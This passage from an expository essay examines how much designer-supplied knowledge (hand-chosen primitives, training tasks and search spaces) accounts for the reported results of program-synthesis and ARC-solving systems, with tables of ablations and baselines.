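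### Starting from the Lisp of 1959

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with a minimal set of starting primitives taken from 1959 Lisp: operations for building lists and taking them apart, a test for the empty list, "if", a little arithmetic, and the Y combinator, which lets a program call itself. The set did not include "map" or "fold". The tasks were 20 basic exercises of the kind first-year students get, such as finding the length of each list in a collection or subtracting one list from another item by item.

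DreamCoder solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. It first invented "fold", which reduces a list to a single result, then "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value, and it defined its other list functions from those two. Computer scientists had already identified these two as the most basic operations of the kind, so the library is good by an outside standard.

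This is evidence that a system can build useful primitives that nobody gave it. It is weaker evidence of generality, because the 20 solved tasks are the same 20 from which it learned. People also picked exercises that all involve lists and recursion, and that shared structure is a hint about which primitives to invent. In a companion experiment, DreamCoder learned 93 percent of 60 physical laws and identities, starting from "map", "fold" and arithmetic. It invented vector operations and a general inverse-square law. But as with BACON, people supplied the relevant quantities, with vectors already written as lists and physical constants in units that make them equal to 1.

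In the other experiments, people supplied more. The drawing tasks came with a pen and operations on angles and distances. The curve-fitting tasks came with adjustable real numbers, which Ellis and colleagues call critical. They also chose a type of neural network to suit each subject, such as an image-processing network for pictures. They argue for systems that begin with rich, broadly useful knowledge and learn the rest, and don't recommend starting from almost nothing because it takes so much computing time.

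Later work tried to reduce the computation DreamCoder required. Stitch, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues (2023), finds code fragments that programs share thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase. LILO, by Gabriel Grand and colleagues (2023), has a language model write candidate programs, uses Stitch to extract new functions from them, and then has the model name and document those functions.

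### The 142 functions that won the 2020 ARC competition

The strongest case for hand-chosen primitives comes from Kaggle's 2020 ARC competition. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind (Icecuber), used no machine learning. His program has 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it or filling in an object's interior. There are 142 functions if you count variants, such as a separate colour-eraser for each of ten colours.

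The program applies up to four of these in a row. That allows about 400 million sequences, few enough for a fast program to work through, especially since it drops any sequence that yields a grid it already has. If no result matches the examples, a second stage overlays partial results to get as close as it can. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee sort failures of such systems into three kinds: the answer is outside the search space, the search doesn't reach it, or the search finds a program that fits the examples by accident. Because this search is so thorough, most of the design effort goes into preventing the first kind by writing the right functions. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) reports that this took 10,000 lines of code.

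Wind wrote the functions after solving tasks by hand. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee say he solved 100 tasks from the harder public set, whereas *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) says 200 tasks in all. Both could be right if the other 100 came from the easier public set. The program's scores vary a great deal with the task set:

| Task set | Score of the 2020 winner |
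|---|---|
| 100 hidden competition tasks | 20.6% |
| 400 public evaluation tasks (harder) | 160 tasks, 40% |
| 400 public training tasks (easier) | 209 tasks, 52% |
| 480 ConceptARC tasks, designed to be easy for people | 52% |

The program solved 46 percent of the 800 public tasks, which include the ones Wind studied. The 47 percent that some accounts credit it with is closest to this figure and is not its score on the hidden tasks.

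If the program solved all 100 of the harder public tasks that Wind had worked through, then it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20 percent, which is almost exactly its score on the hidden tasks. Nobody has published how many of the 100 it solved, so the agreement may be partly luck. But the drop from 40 percent on the harder public tasks to 20.6 percent on the hidden ones is what one would expect if the functions fitted the tasks Wind had seen much better than new ones.

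Even the hidden score may be slightly inflated. *Formal Fields* (2020), by a participant, points out that almost a thousand entrants could submit three times a day for three months, so by the end the tasks "were not really unseen". It says Wind guessed which ideas the hidden tasks might contain and added them to his language.

The functions did carry over to some extent, since they were enough to solve a fifth of the hidden tasks. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that the winner scored 52 percent on ConceptARC, compared with 91 percent for people and 25 percent for GPT-4. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), all the 2020 entries combined would have reached 49 percent on the hidden tasks. Many people's pooled guesses about useful grid operations therefore covered about half of a benchmark that François Chollet had designed to resist this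 kind of preparation.

A better search did not make up for weaker functions. ARGA, the graph-based solver that did well on single-row grids, needed about a thousandth as many candidates as Wind's program on 160 object tasks, but it solved slightly fewer of them, except on those about moving objects. Its designers attributed the shortfall to their smaller language.

### When the language is ordinary Python

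Bober-Irizar and Banerjee built a special language because they thought searching through all Python programs would be extremely difficult and inefficient. Within months, language models had made such a search easier. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and keep those that fitted the examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists his result as 50 percent on the public evaluation tasks.

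By 2025 such systems were scoring well above those that relied on hand-built languages. Eric Pang's solver, which follows DreamCoder in keeping a growing library but has a language model write the programs, scored 77.1 percent at about four dollars a task. *MADIL* (2025) describes a system of the older type, with general search algorithms and a separate hand-written package of patterns and functions for grids, much as GPS had its task environments. Vahdati and colleagues list it at 15.1 percent. The systems had very different amounts of computing power, and public tasks may have leaked into the models' training data. Vahdati and colleagues find that the few systems tested on both public and private tasks usually scored 10 to 20 points lower on the private ones. That is a good reason to discount Pang's score, but a drop of that size would still leave it well above MADIL's.

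For these systems, nobody has to guess which operations the tasks will need, so an answer almost never lies outside the search space. The knowledge that narrows the search is now in the model's sense of which Python programs are likely. Hernandez and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of what that sense contains. They compared PushGP with GPT-4o on the 25 PSB2 problems, with 100 attempts at each. PushGP saw 200 examples. GPT-4o saw the same examples, or a description in English, or both, and wrote Python without importing any packages. The table gives the number of successful attempts on five problems:

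| Problem | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greatest common divisor | 14 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Problems solved at least once, of 25 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

The bottom row makes PushGP look stronger than it is, because one success in 100 counts as a solution, and PushGP succeeded only once on Camel Case. The individual rows are more useful. The description of Middle Character includes the rule (return the middle character, or the middle two if the length is even), and the description of Fuel Cost includes the arithmetic, so GPT-4o only had to translate them into code. When it had to work out the same rules from examples, it nearly always failed, while PushGP succeeded more than half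 the time.

GPT-4o did well from examples alone on Fizz Buzz and the greatest common divisor, which are among the most common exercises on the internet. An earlier study by the same group also found that the model succeeded mostly on problems that appear often online. It seems to have had something like a large library of familiar programs and recognised which one fit the examples. It resembles a DSL whose designer had seen the tasks, except that no one chose the programs by hand and it is difficult to find out which ones the model knows. The same difficulty affects systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite ordinary code.

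This makes the removal experiment much harder. An evaluator can delete "fill in an object's interior" from Wind's 142 functions and run the program again. Banning packages, as Hernandez and colleagues did, removes a language model's ready-made functions but not its knowledge of how to write them.

Some of the best solvers no longer write programs. Jeremy Berman's 2024 system had language models generate Python functions, which he valued because anyone can run and test them. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his switch to plain English instructions, which a model then has to follow itself. Vahdati and colleagues list the newer system at 79.6 percent. They report that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96 percent on the original ARC and 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, and scores have risen since. They caution that the companies do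 not disclose what data, including synthetic puzzles, they used to train such models.

Neural solvers can still use hand-written knowledge of grids. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one built for a competition that allows 12 hours for 240 tasks on four modest GPUs. The solver scores its candidate answers by how well they hold up when it rotates the grid or swaps colours, then discards implausible ones with hand-written functions that encode assumptions about ARC tasks. These functions now affect only which answers the system submits, not which ones it can produce. Because they are separate code, an evaluator could switch them off and measure the difference.

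## Can the training tasks carry the designer's knowledge?

Training tasks are harder to remove than hand-written functions, because the system has already turned them into network weights or library functions by the time it is tested. To measure what the tasks contributed, researchers have to change them and repeat the training.

### An easier task before the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) describes an early experiment of this kind. His system, OOPS, searches for a program that solves the current task. It gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability, and doubles the total time until one solves the task. It stores every successful program, and later candidates can reuse the stored code or use it to raise the probabilities of particular instructions.

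The hard task was the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all the smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it.

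Schmidhuber gave OOPS 68 general instructions, for things like arithmetic and procedure calls, and three for the puzzle. One moves a disk, and two swap the roles of the pegs. With these 71 instructions, OOPS did not get beyond three disks in a week.

He then added two more instructions, one that writes a 1 and one that writes a 2, and put an easier task first, which was to write n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. This task also has a recursive solution, which is to write a 1, call the same program for n − 1, and write a 2. OOPS found it in about 0.3 days. Within another two or three days, while working on three disks, it found a program for Hanoi that then solved every size up to 30.

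The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three look up the stored program for ones and twos and raise the probability of that program's five instructions, including those for defining a procedure and calling it recursively. The other seven solve the puzzle. Schmidhuber calculates that the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, while the seven essential instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14 without the easier task. He estimates that the easier task made the search about 1,000 times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

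OOPS discovered this use of the old program without help. But Schmidhuber knew that Hanoi has a recursive solution, and he chose the easier task to teach OOPS something about recursion. Similarly, the list exercises given to DreamCoder all hinted at recursion.

He also lists other help he gave, such as numbering the pegs and supplying the number of disks. He raised the starting probabilities of six instructions by hand too, including the one that boosts instructions from stored programs. If all 73 instructions had started equally likely, the program's three opening instructions would have had a chance of 1 in 389,017 instead of about 1 in 330. That drop is about as large as the whole saving from the easier task, so the task helped only because the designer had already made OOPS likely to consult its old solutions.

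### Training examples that leave something out

OOPS learned from 60 tasks that a person had chosen one by one. Neural networks need far more, so researchers usually write a program that generates tasks at random. Their choice of settings for that program also influences what the system will learn, even if they don't intend it to.

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, tested this with Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with walls and picks up or puts down markers. They trained an existing type of network to write a Karel program from five pairs of before-and-after grids. It was right 73.52 percent of the time on the usual test set, which came from the same generator as the training data. When they kept the test programs but drew new grids, spreading features such as grid size and the number of walls and markers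 more evenly, accuracy fell to 27.9 percent.

Changing the programs hurt accuracy as much. The network succeeded on only 0.64 percent of programs with one "while" loop inside another, which were rare in training. More surprisingly, it did badly on programs with no loops or conditions, getting 16 percent of those with one action right and 73 percent of those with eight, although the shorter ones should be easier. It scored 99.24 percent on such programs from the original test set. Shin and colleagues found that every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one move.

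To test the effect of the data alone, Shin and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same programs but with the evenly sampled grids. On one set of grids crowded with large piles of markers, accuracy rose from 0.04 percent to 69 percent. On 36 exercises written for students, the number solved rose only from 4 to 7. When they also varied the number of examples shown during training, the network trained on the original grids solved 12 exercises and the one trained on the evenly sampled grids solved 11. Sampling evenly therefore helps with the features someone thought to even out, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose those features by hand.

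A test set from the same generator cannot reveal such gaps, since it omits whatever the training set omits. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) raises the same objection to test sets that researchers choose because they look hard. It instead searches automatically for the kind of data on which a given network does worst.

### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

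In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, far fewer than a typical language model has. It scored 41 percent on the public evaluation tasks of the original ARC. Its designers credited the score to a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out details.

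ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, first checked the score on tasks it keeps off the internet. HRM reached 32 percent there, and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time and published the results that August in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*:

| Change | Effect on the public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size | within about 5 points of HRM |
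| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | score doubles |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | close to the best score |
| Make 30 altered copies | within 4 percent of the best score |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' own examples | 31 percent instead of 41 |

HRM's hierarchy contributed little compared with a transformer, the standard type of network behind language models. It may have contributed even less than the table suggests, because HRM used more computation than the transformer. The loop that feeds the model's answer back for revision mattered much more, mostly during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

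HRM, in the last row, was trained on 960 tasks: 400 ARC training tasks, 160 from the similar ConceptARC collection, and the 400 evaluation tasks themselves. From the evaluation tasks, it used only the worked examples that every solver may see, not the answers to the test grids, so this was not cheating. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks from the training set, HRM kept about three quarters of its score. The foundation concluded that HRM mostly learns each evaluation task from that task's own examples and stores a solution in its weights.

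This result shows that HRM did not owe most of its score to one form of hidden help, a large collection of similar puzzles. However, the rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of each task teach the network that a rule usually stays the same under those changes. People supplied that knowledge of ARC entirely through the training data.

Two later studies support some of these findings and qualify others. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, also found that a single module does about as well as two, but they disagree with ARC Prize about revision at test time. HRM learns when to stop revising, but the released code always ran the maximum number of passes. When Ge and colleagues let the model stop by itself, its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles rose from about 55 percent to above 90. They had no ARC results yet, so the two findings may hold for different puzzles. *How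 to Train Your HRM* reports that training on other tasks beforehand gives early gains that may not last, which agrees with the ablation on the 560 tasks. However, it also found that further training at test time works best on the training and evaluation tasks together.

### The table of task identifiers

When HRM answers, it receives a test grid and an identifier, but not the task's examples. The identifier encodes the task and how the grid was altered, and HRM uses it to look up a learned entry in a table. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this entry as the only channel between a task's examples and its test grid.

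The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, works the same way with a single network of 7 million parameters. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a released copy of TRM either random identifiers or a blank one and changed nothing else. In both cases, its score on the 400 evaluation tasks dropped from 40 percent to zero. With the correct identifiers, a single attempt at each puzzle scored 29.25 percent, and the rest of the 40 came from a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. Repeated passes added little to this copy's score, which was 38.25 percent after one pass and 40.5 after four.

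A drop to zero shows that the model needs the identifier, but it does not show cheating, because the model stores what it learned from the examples in the identifier's entry. Such a model therefore cannot attempt a new task until someone has trained an entry for that task.

The table is also very large, because every altered copy of every puzzle has its own entry. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, count about 448 million parameters in it for the original ARC, while the networks themselves have 7 to 27 million. They note that published model sizes leave the table out. They built a smaller one that combines separate parts for the puzzle, the rotation or reflection, and the recolouring, plus a short part specific to each entry. In effect, they moved some of the knowledge about symmetry from the training data into the design of the model.

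They then tested the effect of extra training examples with both tables. The extra examples came from programs that generate new grids for the public training tasks. Michael Hodel had written such programs by hand for the original ARC, in a collection called Re-ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent write them in Hodel's special-purpose language and then checked the results. The percentages are for public evaluation tasks, with two attempts allowed:

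| Benchmark | Extra examples | Full table | Smaller table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ARC | none | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| Original ARC | Re-ARC | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | none | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | new generators | 28.2 | 37.2 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the extra examples mattered more than anything else Zhao and colleagues measured. None of the examples came from the evaluation tasks, so they helped by transfer from the training tasks. ARC Prize's ablation had found only limited transfer, but it had removed ordinary tasks with a few examples each. Zhao and colleagues argue that the generators add no knowledge beyond the original training tasks. The generators add no new rules, but whoever writes one must first solve the task and then decide what can vary. If three examples show a line between two blue cells, a learner has to guess whether the distance between the cells matters, while a thousand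 generated examples would show whether it does.

### Making new puzzles in bulk

Generators like Re-ARC produce more examples of existing rules. The leading entries of 2024 and 2025 also trained on invented rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 Python programs, called seeds, by hand for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which won the top paper award in ARC Prize 2024. Each seed solves one ARC training task, generates new grids for it, and includes an English description of the idea. A language model mixed the descriptions into new ones and wrote programs for them. Li and colleagues then added 60 seeds for training tasks that were still hard for their models, and expanded the collection to 400,000 problems.

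They write that the seeds "impart a prior upon the system". In their tests, generating more problems kept improving the score, but adding more seeds soon stopped helping. They attribute this to each seed introducing a few core concepts, so that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. If so, a person can supply most of what the training needs in about a hundred short programs. Some knowledge also came from the language model. With the same seeds, the combined score rose from 19.5 to 26.5 percent when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of a cheaper model.

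The 2025 winner went further. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, by Sorokin and Puget, reports that the winner's training data included 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which they expanded to 3.2 million by altering them. NVIDIA, their employer, says the strategy was to move the complex reasoning into producing the data, so that a small model only had to recognise and adapt patterns during the competition. The winning entry scored 24 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

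More puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, further trained a later version of the winning model. Before this training, the model averaged 28.96 on hidden tasks. Training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised this to 31.72. When they added 95,993 synthetic tasks built from 12,000 rules, the score was 28.61. Repeated runs of the same model typically differ by about two points, so the synthetic tasks may not have done harm, but they did not improve the score.

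One likely reason is that the new puzzles did not look much like ARC. The output had the same shape as the input in 10 percent of the synthetic examples, against 70 percent in the public evaluation set, and the synthetic grids were about twice as large. As with Karel, it matters whether the training data resembles the test. The model had also already seen more than three million synthetic puzzles, so it may have had little left to learn from such data.

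### Can training cover a whole domain?

A private test set protects against a system that has memorised answers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that it no longer protects ARC against a subtler problem, which they call knowledge overfitting. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones and a model has trained on enough similar tasks, each private task will be close to something the model already knows.

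*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles, solves them, checks its solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that worked, repeating the process for millions of puzzles. The model would then need little or no adaptation at test time. Comparing public and private scores would not reveal this, because the training covers both sets equally well. The foundation believes this has already happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose, and wants future private tasks to differ in kind from the public examples.

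The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each grid as rows of digits, and the usual viewer shows each digit as a colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, both of which match ARC's colours. The model almost certainly learned this colour code from ARC data in its training.

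This does not show that millions of puzzles were there too. ARC has been public since 2019, and a model could pick up the colours from web pages that discuss it. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped. The training method is practical, since NVIDIA's public dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* provides ARC-style puzzles for training language models by trial and error. But we lack a measurement of the effect in a leading model, and outsiders cannot make one without knowing what the model trained on.

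### Is learning from data a general ability?

A good reply is that people also learn from examples that others choose, and nobody credits a textbook's author with the answers of a pupil who learned algebra from it. HRM's design learned Sudoku, mazes and ARC without a new set of rules for each. GPS needed a person to write a package for every subject, while a learning system needs only data, much of which a language model can now write. Chollet and colleagues themselves call the ability of recent models to adapt to somewhat unfamiliar tasks genuine progress.

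The reply is right about the learning method, but whether the trained system is general is a separate question. A method is general if it works on many subjects when given suitable data, while a trained system is general if it can handle tasks for which nobody supplied such data. A high ARC score after dense training on ARC-like puzzles is much better evidence that the method is general than that the trained system is.

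The same result can often be explained either by general problem-solving ability or by similarity between the training and test tasks. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) reports that a trained ARC model solved more than 13 percent of the original ARC test tasks when only its task embedding, less than 0.01 percent of its weights, could change. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had learned to infer rules in general, but also that some test tasks may resemble the training tasks.

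To separate the two readings, an evaluator could keep the model fixed and test it on two sets of tasks that people find equally hard, one built on concepts in its training data and the other on concepts the data lacked. If the training tasks carried the knowledge, the model should do well on the familiar concepts and badly on the new ones. If it learned a general way to work out rules, the two scores should be close. If the results fall between these cases, the evaluator could count how many new examples the model needs to do as well on the new concepts, and note who has to write them.

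*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test. Its model has no task identifiers, reads a task's examples when it answers, and did not train on any examples from the evaluation tasks. It scored 29.5 percent on the original ARC. After fixing the model's weights, the researchers generated new puzzles larger than those in the examples. The model extended lines correctly in all 48 cases, at distances of up to eight cells, after seeing examples with distances of one to three. It did less well at sorting bars by height. After examples with two to four bars, it got 29 of 36 answers right with six bars but only 1 of 24 with eight.

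In a follow-up on sorting eight bars, one example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the failure was partly in extending the rule beyond the examples and partly in carrying it out.

These puzzles vary a problem's size more than its concept. The model was trained on Li and colleagues' synthetic problems and a private collection, so its training may have included many problems involving lines and sorting. Li and colleagues' seeds would allow a stricter experiment because they are an explicit list. An evaluator could delete every seed that involves symmetry, regenerate the problems, retrain the model, and test it on symmetry tasks. The evaluator would also have to check the new problems for symmetry, since the language model that mixes the seeds could reintroduce the concept from its own training.

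## Is the search method or the search space doing the work?

Designers of a new system often change both the search space and the search method. If the new system solves 70 percent of some tasks and the old one solves 15 percent, either change could account for the gain. To separate their effects, an evaluator needs two more runs, one with the new method in the old space and one with the old method, or a simple baseline, in the new space. A common baseline is random search, which tries candidates at random and keeps the best.

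These invented percentages show one possible outcome:

| | New space | Old space |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 70 | 20 |
| Baseline | 65 | 15 |

Nearly all of the improvement here comes from the search space. The new space adds 50 points with either method, while the new method adds 5 points in either space. Statisticians call these figures main effects. A main effect is the average effect of changing one component, taken over both versions of the other.

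The same 70 and 15 could also come with quite different numbers in between, again invented:

| | New space | Old space |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 70 | 20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 15 |

Now suppose the new space alone adds 5 points, the new method alone also adds 5, and the two together add 55. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on the other. Each main effect averages 27.5 points, far more than either change adds by itself. FlashFill is probably a case of this kind, since its search and language were designed for each other.

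An evaluator who only removes parts from the finished system can misjudge such a case. Removing the new search method lowers the score by 50 points, and so does removing the new search space. Anyone who runs just one of these ablations will credit nearly all of the gain to the part they removed.

Few published experiments test all four combinations of method and representation. Hocquette and Cropper kept the same learner and changed the representation in their ILP experiment, while ARC Prize mostly changed the method and kept the puzzles the same in its ablations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

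### Random networks in a well-designed space

The best-known use of a random baseline is in neural architecture search, where a program designs a neural network. The program usually designs one small block, called a cell, by choosing how its parts connect and which operation each connection applies. People choose the available operations, the number of cells and how to stack them. Two prominent early searches took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days.

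Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the elaborate methods gained over random search. They used the search space of DARTS, a leading method that chooses operations by gradient descent. One of their random searches trained many cells briefly and continued only with the best quarter at each stage. Another trained a single set of weights for all candidates to share, which made comparing them cheap. The benchmarks were word prediction, scored by perplexity, and the classification of small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

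| Method, all in comparable spaces | Word prediction, perplexity | Photographs, average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the designers of DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76 |

The better random search matched DARTS on words and came within a tenth of a percentage point on photographs. The gap had looked much larger with the earlier baseline, which tried only 8 random cells for words and 24 for photographs, while Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping version tried more than 300 and more than 700. When they repeated the shared-weights search on words with new random seeds, it scored 56.5 instead of 55.5, so chance alone can produce differences as large as those between the leading methods.

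Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared search methods with an even weaker baseline, the average random network. For each of eight methods, they drew eight random networks from the method's own search space and trained them the same way as the networks the method had found. Across five image datasets, search did worse than the random average in 13 of 40 comparisons, and its largest gain over that average was under 3 percent.

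Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and all of them scored between 96.18 and 97.56 percent. Changing the training procedure could shift accuracy by more than three points. Even a deliberately poor list of operations lowered the scores by only 0.18 points, so the researchers credit the hand-designed structure around those operations.

If random networks perform well on average, that suggests a well-designed search space or a good training procedure. Random search, which keeps the best of many random networks, is a fairer test of a search method. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing against both the average random network and random search.

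*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the best of k random tries should fall in about the top 100/k percent of the search space, so 100 tries should reach about the top 1 percent. That is enough if the space contains many strong networks, but random search does poorly in some large spaces.

A good search method can also help in a space that people have engineered. On NASBench-101, a collection of already trained networks, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 93.66 percent from 2,000 random tries, against 94.18 percent for the best possible choice. For detecting faked faces, *NAS-FAS* (2020) found that gradient-based search did better than random sampling in all four spaces it tested, although the choice of space also made a large difference.

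One recent study comes close to filling the whole grid. In the system that Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) describe in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model designs a network and divides it into as many as 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. A conventional algorithm then searches the combinations. They compare this space with einspace, an earlier one that people built from a grammar of basic operations. The numbers are test errors in percent:

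| Task | Model-built space, evolution | Model-built space, random search | einspace, evolution | einspace, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.49 | 0.46 | 2.08 | 12.99 |
| CIFARTile (tiled photographs) | 8.48 | 11.28 | 37.24 | 69.10 |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 31.39 | 33.51 | 38.14 | 38.54 |

Random search in the model-built space beat evolution in einspace on all three tasks. The search method mattered much more in einspace than in the model-built space, at least on the first two tasks, so the method and the space also interact. The conditions were unequal, however, because evolution in einspace started from human-designed networks, which random search did not have, and the model-built space came out of an earlier round of up to 160 trials.

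### How much people write for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The same question applies to systems in which a language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, found unusually large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid three points wide in every dimension, with no three on a line.

People wrote most of the program in advance. Their skeleton takes the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line, so every candidate program produces a legal set. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The best program found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, against a previous record of 496. The model and the search produced the priorities, but people supplied the idea of building the set greedily.

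AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, needs less of this scaffolding. It can change whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch typically changed one function of up to 20 lines. In each round, a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator runs and scores the results. People still write the evaluator and the instructions, so they decide what form a solution takes and what counts as progress.

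Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, typically after a few hours of preparation per problem. They report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when an expert on the problem used it. The choice of score also mattered. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score that depended smoothly on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch.

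A single sentence of advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on one problem, finding small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to leave out as many of the plane's q² points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately reached that scale and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

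### Nine problems at twenty dollars each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran the controls that such systems usually lack. Since AlphaEvolve is not public, they tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from the company Sakana AI. It keeps a population of programs, selects parents for quality and variety, and combines several language models. They compared it with two baselines:

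- Independent sampling asks a language model for a program many times, with the same prompt, and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more after adding three of the earlier ones and their scores to the prompt, and so on for ten rounds before it starts afresh. It picks the three at random from those that ran without errors, so it never favours the better ones.

All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same instructions, which contained very little mathematical advice, and each had 20 dollars per problem. The nine problems came from AlphaEvolve's original publication. The table gives AlphaEvolve's results too, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge:

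| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
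| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Longest to shortest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

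Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so repeating the runs could change some of the close results. But the results in the table don't suggest that its extra machinery helped much at this budget, even though Gideoni and colleagues had adjusted its settings to help it.

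They then changed the search space. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. If both are zero or negative at the centre, they cannot both become non-negative for good very close to the centre. The problem is to find the exact limit, and any such function gives an upper bound on it. AlphaEvolve had lowered the upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting three coefficients in a formula that mathematicians had chosen.

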